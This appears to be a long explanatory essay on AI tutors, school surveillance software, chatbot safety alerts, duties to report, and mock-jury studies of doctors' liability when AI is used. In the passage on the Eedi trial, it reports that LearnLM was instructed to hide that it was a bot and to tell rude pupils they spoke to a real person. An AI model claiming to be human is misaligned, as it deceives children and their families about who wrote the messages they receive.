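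An AI can also hold pupils back without saying anything false. Eedi cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues at a Turkish high school, in which pupils practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot. They did better while using it, but in a later test without it they did worse than pupils who had never used it. A teacher therefore has to watch whether the pupil is still doing the thinking. A teacher who approves messages one at a time may not notice when the pupil has stopped, because a series of reasonable hints can add up to the whole solution.

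### What new laws require of schools

In June 2026, California enacted a law to ensure that people teach its schoolchildren. GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) reproduces the text, which defines public school employees and contractors performing services in public schools as natural persons (human beings). A school therefore cannot appoint an AI as a teacher, counsellor or nurse. But the law does not ban AI tutors or specify how closely a teacher must supervise one. As written, it apparently allows one teacher to sit in a room while 30 children talk to software. It is also unclear how the rule for contractors applies to an online company whose AI chats with pupils.

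The original bill went much further and would have stopped schools from requiring staff to use educational technology. Local News Matters (2026) reports that legislators narrowed it because of concerns about how it would work in practice. New Jersey is considering a similar requirement for human employees, according to News 12 New Jersey's *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (2026).

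An older California requirement may protect pupils better. Under it, school districts must give teachers a substantial part in choosing teaching materials, including technology, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 2148*. Teachers can then ask for evidence about errors and supervision while the school can still reject the product.

Saunders (2026) reports in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* that Florida parents must opt in before pupils in public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools. The rule probably would not cover Tutor CoPilot, because the pupil talks only to the tutor. Eedi is harder to classify, because pupils mostly read text that the AI wrote and a tutor approved.

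Permission also means little if families don't know when AI is involved. The Eedi trial took place in Britain, so these American rules did not apply. The researchers told pupils beforehand that tutors might use AI, but the screen did not show in which sessions they did. LearnLM's instructions prohibited it from letting pupils know it was a bot, and included a reply telling rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. That reply is at least partly true while a tutor reads and approves every message, but it would be false if the AI replied by itself. If a pupil believed it then, he couldn't tell his parents that software wrote the message that upset him.

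### Who answers for a bad message

In an invented case based on the trial's instructions, a 13-year-old boy types "I don't care" halfway through a fractions problem. The instructions listed those words as an example of rudeness and suggested a reply about manners, although LearnLM was also supposed to be friendly to rude pupils. LearnLM drafts a rebuke, and the tutor approves it within seconds. The boy, who was already upset about something at home, logs off in tears.

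In the real trial, the tutors took "ultimate responsibility" for every interaction. That seems fair if this tutor had two chats open, because she could see the boy's words and change the reply. If the company had given her ten, she would be close to a moral crumple zone. She would still owe the boy an apology, but most of the blame would belong to the managers who set her workload. A tutor using Tutor CoPilot would have less of an excuse, since she would have asked for the suggestion and chosen to send it.

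The tutoring company has to explain the instructions as well as the workload. Someone decided that "I don't care" was rude, and could have foreseen that an unhappy child would type it. Under Thompson's test, never having heard of this boy would not excuse the company's executives. They would be more clearly to blame if they had raised the number of chats per tutor without measuring what tutors missed.

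The developer is responsible for faults in the model that its customers could not reasonably find or fix. In the trial, LearnLM put a Chinese word for "triangle" into an English message. If Google knew that this happened regularly, it should have warned the companies using the model. In the boy's case, LearnLM followed an instruction, so the people who wrote the instruction are more to blame. Google shared that responsibility because its staff ran the trial jointly with Eedi.

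The school chose the product, and the boy had to use it in class, so his parents will reasonably go to the school first. His teachers may also have known that he was having a difficult time, which the online tutor could not see. The school should be able to show his parents what the AI drafted, what the tutor changed and how many other pupils she was supervising. Eedi logged every draft and edit during the trial, so such a record is practical. The parents may also ask whether the software should have alerted someone to the boy's distress, which is a separate duty from choosing a kind reply.

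A school should keep its own copy of these records because the tutoring company may close. FEV Tutor added Tutor CoPilot to all its sessions after the study, but the company was no longer active by January 2025, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*. A parent with a question about one of those sessions would now probably have only the school to ask.

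## Software that alerts adults when a child seems to be in danger

Many American schools pay a company to scan what pupils write and warn staff about signs of suicide, abuse or violence. One company, Gaggle, monitors about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to The Hechinger Report, which investigated the service in 2025 with the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. An online tutor can see a pupil becoming upset during a lesson, but adults who rely on monitoring software may not know that anything is wrong until an alert arrives.

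Suppose that at 11.40 on a Sunday night a 14-year-old girl writes in a document on her school laptop that she can't see the point of going on and that her stepfather frightens her.

### From the laptop to the school

Gaggle's software scans school laptops at all hours, and also a pupil's own device if she logs into her school account on it. It will miss a message if she writes it somewhere else or phrases it in a way the software doesn't recognise. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told The Hechinger Report that pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

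If the software flags the document, it sends a screenshot to a Gaggle employee, who decides whether the problem might be serious. The employee has never met the girl and might take her words for a short story. She might not even have written them, since a screenshot can show what someone posted without establishing who wrote it (School Security Leadership, *How Schools Can Identify and Respond to Online Safety Concerns*, 2026). Many companies appear to skip human review. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six reported having a human review team.

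If a Gaggle employee thinks the problem is serious, the company alerts the school, and it phones if the danger seems imminent. The school's contact may be asleep late on a Sunday, or the number may belong to someone who no longer works there. To save time, Gaggle sends a link that opens a screenshot without a password for 72 hours. The links previously had no time limit, and the Vancouver school district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents.

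The official who opens the link has to decide whom to call. As with any handoff, she needs to know what came before, but the screenshot may show only part of what the girl wrote. If it leaves out the line about the stepfather, the official may well phone him.

In rare cases where nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child. The officers may know even less than the official would have, and the stepfather may open the door. Some districts involve police sooner. In Baltimore, alerts from GoGuardian, a competitor of Gaggle, went to school police on nights and weekends (Jackson, 2026, *Your Kids Are Being Watched*).

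### Why most alerts are false

Few of the messages pupils write reveal serious danger, so even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alerts. Suppose pupils write 100,000 messages, of which 20 reveal a genuine danger. The software flags 90 per cent of those 20 and 0.5 per cent of the rest. A reviewer then passes on 95 per cent of the genuine alerts and 10 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Genuine | False | Share that are genuine |
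|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils write messages | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| Software flags some | 18 | About 500 | 3.5% |
| Reviewer passes some on | About 17 | About 50 | 25% |

The reviewer cuts the number of alerts the school must handle from about 518 to 67, but misses about one child whom the software had found. The results also depend on how common danger is. If 200 of the messages were genuine instead of 20, the same software would produce 180 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so 26 per cent would be real before review. A company that tests its software on a collection of worrying messages will therefore find a much higher share of real alerts than a school will.

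However, one person would need about 17 hours to review 518 alerts at two minutes each. Suppose that 5 of the 17 pupils whose alerts reach the school need help the same night. If the school gets the alerts only in the morning, it can help 12 pupils in time. It could help as many if the software caught only 63 per cent of the genuine messages but the alerts arrived at once. To reduce the delay, it would be better to have enough reviewers for the busiest hours, and to have them read the apparent emergencies first, than to send every alert straight to the school. The counsellor would otherwise have to sort through all the alerts herself and would probably develop alert fatigue.

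Figures on false alert rates are scarce because companies do not publish them. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle's software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). The software flagged one pupil for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

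Roughly a third of the Lawrence alerts concerned something real, a slightly higher share than in the invented example. But an alert can be worth following up even if no one is in danger, and there is no way to tell from the records how many pupils were in danger and missed by the software.

### Pupils helped and pupils harmed

Officials in Lawrence say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to ask for help by typing messages they knew a staff member would read. Such cases are good evidence that alerts sometimes help a child, but they can't show how often, or whether an adult would have found out anyway.

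Hechinger found no independent research showing that monitoring lowers suicide rates or reduces violence. In a 2023 study, the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the study, told Hechinger that extra alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver is paying Gaggle $328,036 over three years, about what one more counsellor would cost. A counsellor could not read the writing of some 22,000 pupils overnight, but could talk to the pupils teachers already worry about. Nobody has tested whether the software or another counsellor would help more children.

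The harm from a false alert depends largely on who responds to it. A counsellor at a Vancouver high school welcomes even minor alerts because they give her a reason to meet pupils she doesn't know. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans after classmates teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched the girl and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

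Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the service as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". He is partly right, because Gaggle did not make the arrest and a Tennessee law passed in 2023 requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. But a company that sells monitoring in a state with such a law can expect some jokes to end in arrests. It could at least have its reviewers mark alerts that look like jokes and include the messages that came before the flagged one.

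In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law for people who may be a danger to themselves or others. Some of those children may have been in great danger, and hospital may have saved them. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. We can't count the 72 cases as successes or failures without knowing what the doctors found.

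The software can also record text that a pupil deletes before sending. In Marana, Arizona, a boy at home with his mother typed a joke about shooting up his school unless he got a better grade, then deleted it within seconds. The school suspended him over the unsent email, and his family has sued, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Family sues Marana school district over never-sent email*.

### A pupil's privacy

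Monitoring can expose what a child has good reason to hide. The Vancouver documents potentially revealed to school officials that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff surveyed during the pilot had found it helpful.

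A pupil who knows that adults are watching may also stop looking for help. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Patterson replies that a school's devices are not the place for unlimited self-exploration. That is reasonable for a pupil who has her own laptop, but pupils whose only device comes from school have nowhere else to look up questions they can't ask at home, and O'Daffer and Bloss's findings suggest that companies monitor these pupils more heavily.

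Schools should at least tell pupils about the software. The Highline pupil could use it to ask for help only because they knew that staff were reading. In Durham, a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle, and an alert then disclosed what a pupil had written. Some pupils who know about the software will write elsewhere, and it will miss what they write. But if a school keeps the software secret, pupils will find out at the first alert and will then have a reason to distrust the adults as well.

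American courts have not settled how far this monitoring may go. In August 2025, current and former pupils in Lawrence sued their district, alleging that it had violated their rights to free speech and to freedom from unreasonable searches. AALRR's *Constitutional Challenges to AI Monitoring Systems in Public Schools* says the plaintiffs accuse Gaggle of deleting pupils' journalism and art, including pictures it mistook for indecent images. According to FindLaw, administrators could not see the images they had to judge. The Kansas Press Association's *In loco parentis, or just plain loco* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs also allege Gaggle seized an email from a pupil to his parents.

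The district argues that the flagged material was not protected speech and that its officials are immune from the suit, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. The district has since replaced Gaggle with another product, ManagedMethods. A federal judge found that the district broke the state's open-records law when pupils asked about the change, and ordered it to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, according to the newspaper's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. The ruling did not address whether the monitoring was constitutional.

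### Chatbots that notify a parent or friend

If the girl told ChatGPT about her feelings instead, her school might never find out, but OpenAI might alert a parent. The company introduced alerts for parents in September 2025 and, in May 2026, a similar service for adults, who can name a friend or relative as a trusted contact. The table draws on OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

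| | Gaggle | ChatGPT alerts to parents | ChatGPT trusted contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Pupils on school devices or accounts | Teenagers who have linked accounts with a parent | Adults who have named a contact |
| Reviewers | Gaggle employees | Trained OpenAI staff | Trained OpenAI staff |
| Recipient | School staff, or rarely the police | One linked parent or guardian | One adult, chosen by the user |
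| What the recipient sees | A screenshot | The kind of concern, without a transcript | The kind of concern, without a transcript |
| Leaving | Families may have no choice | Teenager or parent can unlink | User or contact can end it |

OpenAI alerts parents to signs of serious self-harm, and also when it bans a teenager's account over conversations about violence. It accepts some false alarms because, as it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. It also said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. For alerts to trusted contacts, it aims to finish its review in under an hour, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). That is fast for a company with so many users but may be too slow for someone in immediate danger.

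It is hard to tell how well the alerts work. In *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, BrightCanary, which sells software for monitoring children, argues that they fail. Its tester posed as a 13-year-old and tried for several weeks to trigger them. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its test involved only one invented teenager. OpenAI could respond to the criticism by publishing how many alerts it sends, how quickly it sends them, and how many are false.

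Suppose the girl's linked parent is the stepfather. He would learn that she might be at risk of serious self-harm, but not what she had written about him. Because he wouldn't see the transcript, she would be better protected than if a school forwarded him Gaggle's screenshot, but he could still question or punish her. She could unlink the accounts, but OpenAI would notify him. She can link only one parent at a time, and she is too young to name a trusted contact.

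OpenAI's reviewers may have read her words about the stepfather, but the company does not explain on its help page what they do when the linked parent seems to be the danger. Adult users get a warning in the chat before a reviewer reads the conversation, but OpenAI describes no such warning for teenagers. The company could let a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, for reviewers to contact instead of the parent. School staff have an advantage because they may know the family and can choose whom to call. The Vancouver counsellor estimates that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases.

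*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out OpenAI's principles for how the model itself should treat users aged 13 to 17. It should put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek help from people they trust, and take extra care when they ask it to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. If the risk is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency or crisis services. The model is therefore meant to persuade the girl to talk to someone, while a separate detection system and OpenAI's staff decide whether to notify her parent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent.

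Such rules describe what the company intends, but a model may not follow them. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* reports that, according to the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without interrupting the conversation. The system apparently detected the danger, but this did not lead to any action that could have helped him.

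### Whether AI companies should have to report

Teachers and doctors in the United States must report suspected child abuse or neglect to the authorities. The girl's teacher might have to report the line about her stepfather after reading it. In some states every adult has this duty, but elsewhere a reviewer at a technology company may not.

The dispute over whether AI companies should have a similar duty grew after Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over scenarios of gun violence. *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees knew. They discussed telling the police, but the company decided only to ban the account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection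 to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI reported users only when it saw an "imminent and credible risk" that they would seriously hurt someone, and it had concluded that these conversations did not meet that threshold (Geist, 2026).

OpenAI later said that it would have referred the messages to the police under its revised rules, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). This is a strong argument for outside rules, because a company had decided alone and in private how much danger the public should tolerate. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, the same centre argues that Canada should bring chatbots under a law with a regulator able to examine such decisions. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls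 for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies that covers how they design their products as well as whom they warn.

Opponents of mandatory reporting worry that it would produce too many reports. The law professor Emily Laidlaw told paNOW that police lack the capacity to receive a report of every suspicion, and that such a rule would catch a lot of behaviour that isn't a problem. If teenagers sent a chatbot 100 million messages a day and the software wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of them, police would get half a million false reports daily. Even if reviewers removed nine in ten, 50,000 a day would remain.

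Some of those reports would harm children. Lurye describes a girl in Florida who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. The sociologist Mike Zajko told BetaKit that compulsory reporting would increase existing concerns about privacy and surveillance. Teenagers who feared a report might also stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and some of them have told nobody else.

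CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* favours voluntary standards, which governments and companies would write with police and health professionals. Geist would require companies to be open about their practices instead of requiring them to report. But voluntary reporting can also be opaque. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, referred two users to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after the company reported what she had told Claude about her violent ideas.

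A teacher's duty to report is a poor model for software that scans everything. A teacher reports a few children she knows, and can first ask what a remark meant. Even so, many reports made by people result in no action, and call screeners in Allegheny County investigated fewer than half of those they received. Giving the duty to the AI system itself would save the time a reviewer takes, but in the invented example more than 96 per cent of its reports would be false. A court also couldn't hold the software responsible for failing to report.

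A narrower duty on companies seems more workable. It would apply only after a trained reviewer had read the conversation and concluded that a particular person was in serious danger. The company would then have to notify someone able to help, not necessarily the police. It would also have to publish its threshold for reporting and the number of reports it makes, as Geist's approach suggests. This duty might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI's reviewers could still have judged the danger too remote. But a regulator could have seen the threshold beforehand and asked the company to lower it.

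### When an alert arrives and nobody acts

Suppose Gaggle's reviewer judged the girl's message correctly and emailed the school at 11.55 p.m., but did not phone. The assistant principal saw the email at midnight, thought it could wait, and forgot about it during a busy Monday morning. On Monday evening the girl took an overdose but survived.

Families have sued schools over similar failures that involved no software. In one case, a teacher allegedly showed officials a text message in which a 12-year-old girl threatened suicide. School policy required the officials to tell her parents as soon as possible, but the family says they didn't, and the girl died about a month later, Good Morning America reports. In another case, a federal appeals court ruled only that parents' allegations against school staff were strong enough for their lawsuit to proceed. The staff had allegedly failed to call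 an ambulance after another pupil knocked the couple's son unconscious. The nurse told his mother he had fainted, and he died by suicide two days later, according to Education Week's *Federal Appeals Court Lets Lawsuit Proceed Against Educators in Student’s Suicide* (2020).

The assistant principal is in a similar position to the officials who saw the text message. She had read the alert and had the authority to act, so she can't claim she didn't know, and a busy morning is a weak excuse for forgetting a child in that much danger. If she had been asleep and never opened the email, much more of the blame would belong to the district for failing to arrange night cover. By Thompson's test, its managers should have known that some alerts would arrive after midnight.

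If Gaggle's reviewer recognised an emergency, the company would share the blame for sending only an email, because its staff knew it was nearly midnight and its procedure is to phone. If she reasonably thought the danger was less urgent, the company should still tell the family how she reached that judgment and how many other alerts she was handling.

A parent or friend who gets an alert from ChatGPT has no professional duty to respond. OpenAI tells trusted contacts, "You're not responsible for keeping them safe," which is fair to a friend who may be on a plane or not know what to do. But the company's reviewers have read the conversation, and they pass the case to someone who hasn't. OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone, and it does not promise to check that the contact has read the message or to alert anyone else.

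A school could make the response more reliable by naming one person to answer alerts each night and requiring her to confirm that she has read each urgent one. If she didn't confirm within ten minutes, the company would phone a second person and keep calling until someone took the case. The school would also record what that person did, so the girl's mother could find out later. None of this would help if staff read the alerts but did little. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received nearly 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. A federal investigation later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' own reports of sexual harassment.

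## How a court and mock juries assigned blame

When a family sues over care that involved software, a court has to decide which defendant did which part of the work and whether they did it badly. Few courts have had to do this, but the Supreme Court of Alabama did part of it in 2023, in a lawsuit over the death of Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose heart screening had come back normal. FindLaw reproduces the opinion, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*.

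### A normal report

Sampson's father had died at 56 of a heart defect he was born with, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. In August 2015 Sampson visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, run by Isaac Health, a company owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff gave each patient up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into its software. The software used built-in rules to label each result "normal" or "abnormal" and produced a report, which went to the doctor and the patient without review by a doctor at HeartWise.

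Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound and his electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal. Saylor had read the electrocardiogram himself and reviewed the report, but he testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. A clinic technician had taken measurements from the images, and Saylor believed only the measurements went to Texas. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told her son he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and a private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease he was born with.

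### What the court decided about each defendant

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors for negligence. She also accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud. The trial judge ended the whole case by summary judgment, a ruling that there is nothing for a jury to decide. The Supreme Court sent part of the case back to the trial court.

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
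|---|---|---|
| Nixon and Saylor, the doctors | Revived | Not alleged |
| Isaac Health, the clinic | Revived | Dismissed |
| HeartWise, the developer | Dismissed | Revived |

The court revived the negligence allegations only because the doctors and the clinic had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them. It did not consider whether anyone had been careless, so its decision does not mean that the doctors lost and the developer won. Two justices dissented from reviving the allegations because the widow had not first asked the judge to correct his mistake.

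The negligence allegations against HeartWise failed largely because they concerned tasks that the licence assigned to the clinic. The widow said that HeartWise had misread Sampson's results, missed his condition and failed to send him to a heart specialist, but the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise had to supply a program with accurate rules, enter the measurements correctly and return the report. The widow did not allege a mistake in any of these, and neither of her experts testified that the software should have flagged a problem. One of them, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme designed for people in their fifties. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which a separate Alabama statute governs, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

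The licence helped HeartWise but did not make it immune from liability. The widow had cited an earlier case in which a hotel vending machine electrocuted a child. The court had let the parents' claim against the distributor go to a jury, because there was evidence that the distributor's contract with the hotel made it responsible for the machine's safety and that it could have foreseen an injury to a guest. In Sampson's case, the court agreed that a serious mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. The widow's claim ran into difficulty because she had accused the company of other people's mistakes. The parents of the boy with seizures would have a stronger case in a court that reasoned the same way, because treating pounds as kilograms is an error in the software itself.

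The fraud allegation against HeartWise concerned its advertising. The company claimed in a brochure that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but said in court that its program was a screening tool and diagnosed nothing. The court held that a jury could find that HeartWise's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic, although his sister, a nurse, had recommended it. The court dismissed the fraud allegation against the clinic because Sampson saw the sign and brochures there only after he had arrived. It did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or contributed to his death, because the company had not raised those points before the trial judge. One justice would have dismissed the allegation against HeartWise too, because no evidence showed that Sampson had read any particular false statement. Even so, other companies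 could face similar claims if they promise patients a diagnosis but leave diagnosis to doctors in their contracts.

The opinion does not mention AI. HeartWise's software compared measurements with set rules, and nobody showed that it had made a mistake, so the case does not settle who pays when an AI gives a wrong answer, or whether a doctor who follows or rejects an AI's answer is negligent. The case is useful because AI companies divide the work in much the same way. Their software produces a finding, and the contract leaves the judgment to a doctor, who may look only at the finding. Such a contract can put the doctor in a moral crumple zone. Nixon and Saylor are not good examples of that, since their own company had licensed the programme and they could have looked at the images.

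### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

With so few rulings to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist. In one version she had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, lung cancer. Xi and Shroff (2025) note in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

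Each participant read one of five versions. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
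| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist was not clearly better or worse off when the AI made the same mistake, but she was worse off in both cases when the AI was right. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed this disadvantage in the brain-bleed case. It made little difference in the cancer case, where the fall from 78.7 to 73.1 per cent could easily be chance, since only about 136 people read each version.

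Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that they sympathise more with the radiologist once they know AI makes mistakes. That may be true, but the error rates don't obviously justify so much sympathy. If half of the AI's alerts are false, an alert still means a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. The 1 per cent figure is also less impressive than it sounds. If only one scan in 100 showed a bleed, a program that called every scan clear would have the same rate. A real jury would need to know how common bleeds are to make sense of either number, and each side's lawyers would have reason to offer only the number that helped them.

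### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's procedure mattered, in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when there is a bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage.

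In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other she read it first without the AI and again with it. Of those who read about the single reading, 74.7 per cent (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent (74 of 140) for the double reading. The lower figure is close to the 56.3 per cent in the earlier study when no AI was used.

The radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed both times, and the patient's injury was the same. Blaming her less is still defensible, because liability for negligence depends on how much care she took, not only on the outcome. But the experiment can't show whether participants credited her for the second look or for forming her own view before she saw the AI's. A third version, in which she read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result, would have separated the two. AJMC (2026) notes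 that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help a radiologist whose AI missed the abnormality.

There is better evidence that double reading protects radiologists in court than that it protects patients. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment rarely changed their findings after seeing the AI's. A hospital that introduces double reading on legal advice should therefore check how often the second reading changes a diagnosis, because if it almost never does, the hospital is paying for a better legal defence and patients gain little.

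### When the AI recommends a treatment

Doctors can reasonably disagree about a treatment, whereas missing a bleed is plainly a mistake. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 American adults would judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Some legal scholars had feared that the law, because it favours standard care, would punish doctors for following unusual advice from an AI.

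In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

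| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

Americans rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, whether or not it was standard. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose, going against both the AI and ordinary practice. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the law leaves doctors free to use their judgment in that situation and need not discourage them from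 using AI.

The differences are small, with American participants rating two doctors who gave the same dose less than half a point apart. Every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to think even the lowest-rated doctor's decision was reasonable. By contrast, most participants in the brain-bleed study sided with the patient when there was no AI. This is probably due partly to the questions, since it is easier to agree that a careful doctor could have chosen a dose than that a radiologist who overlooked a bleed did her duty.

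### Why overriding the AI is risky

A radiologist has to decide before she knows whether the AI is right. If she agrees with it and both are wrong, the AI's agreement does little to protect her, since half or more of the mock jurors still sided with the patient unless they knew how rarely the AI missed anything. If she overrides the AI and it was right, she is worse off than if she had worked without it. She is often safest acting on every alert, because a patient who has an unnecessary scan is much less likely to sue than one whose bleed she dismissed.

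Doctors call this defensive medicine, meaning tests or treatment that protect the doctor from a lawsuit more than they help the patient. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that it will cause patients anxiety and needless follow-up, and raise costs for everyone. This is a prediction, because the mock-jury studies did not measure what radiologists do.

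Suppose an AI flags 100 stroke patients' scans for bleeding, and half of the alerts are false. A radiologist who uses her own judgment correctly dismisses 40 of the 50 false alerts but also dismisses 2 of the 50 real bleeds. If she acted on all 100 alerts, she would protect those two patients, but up to 40 others who might urgently need a clot-dissolving drug would get it late or not at all. Each of the two patients with a missed bleed could bring a strong lawsuit, whereas the 40 would have difficulty showing that the delay had harmed them, and some would never learn that the alert was false.

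Working radiologists do not seem to defer much to AI so far. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 who used software to look for brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression, and only 12 found its false alarms rare enough to be acceptable. A radiologist who has seen dozens of false alerts may have good reason to dismiss the next one, but a juror who hears only about the one alert that was correct will find her dismissal harder to understand.

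Jurors may also see the alert, because some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. The record can help a harmed patient, who might otherwise never learn that the software had found the bleed. It also gives the radiologist a reason to worry about every alert she dismisses, and she may already be worried. In a survey of breast imaging specialists cited in the same article, more than 52 per cent said fear of a lawsuit caused them stress.

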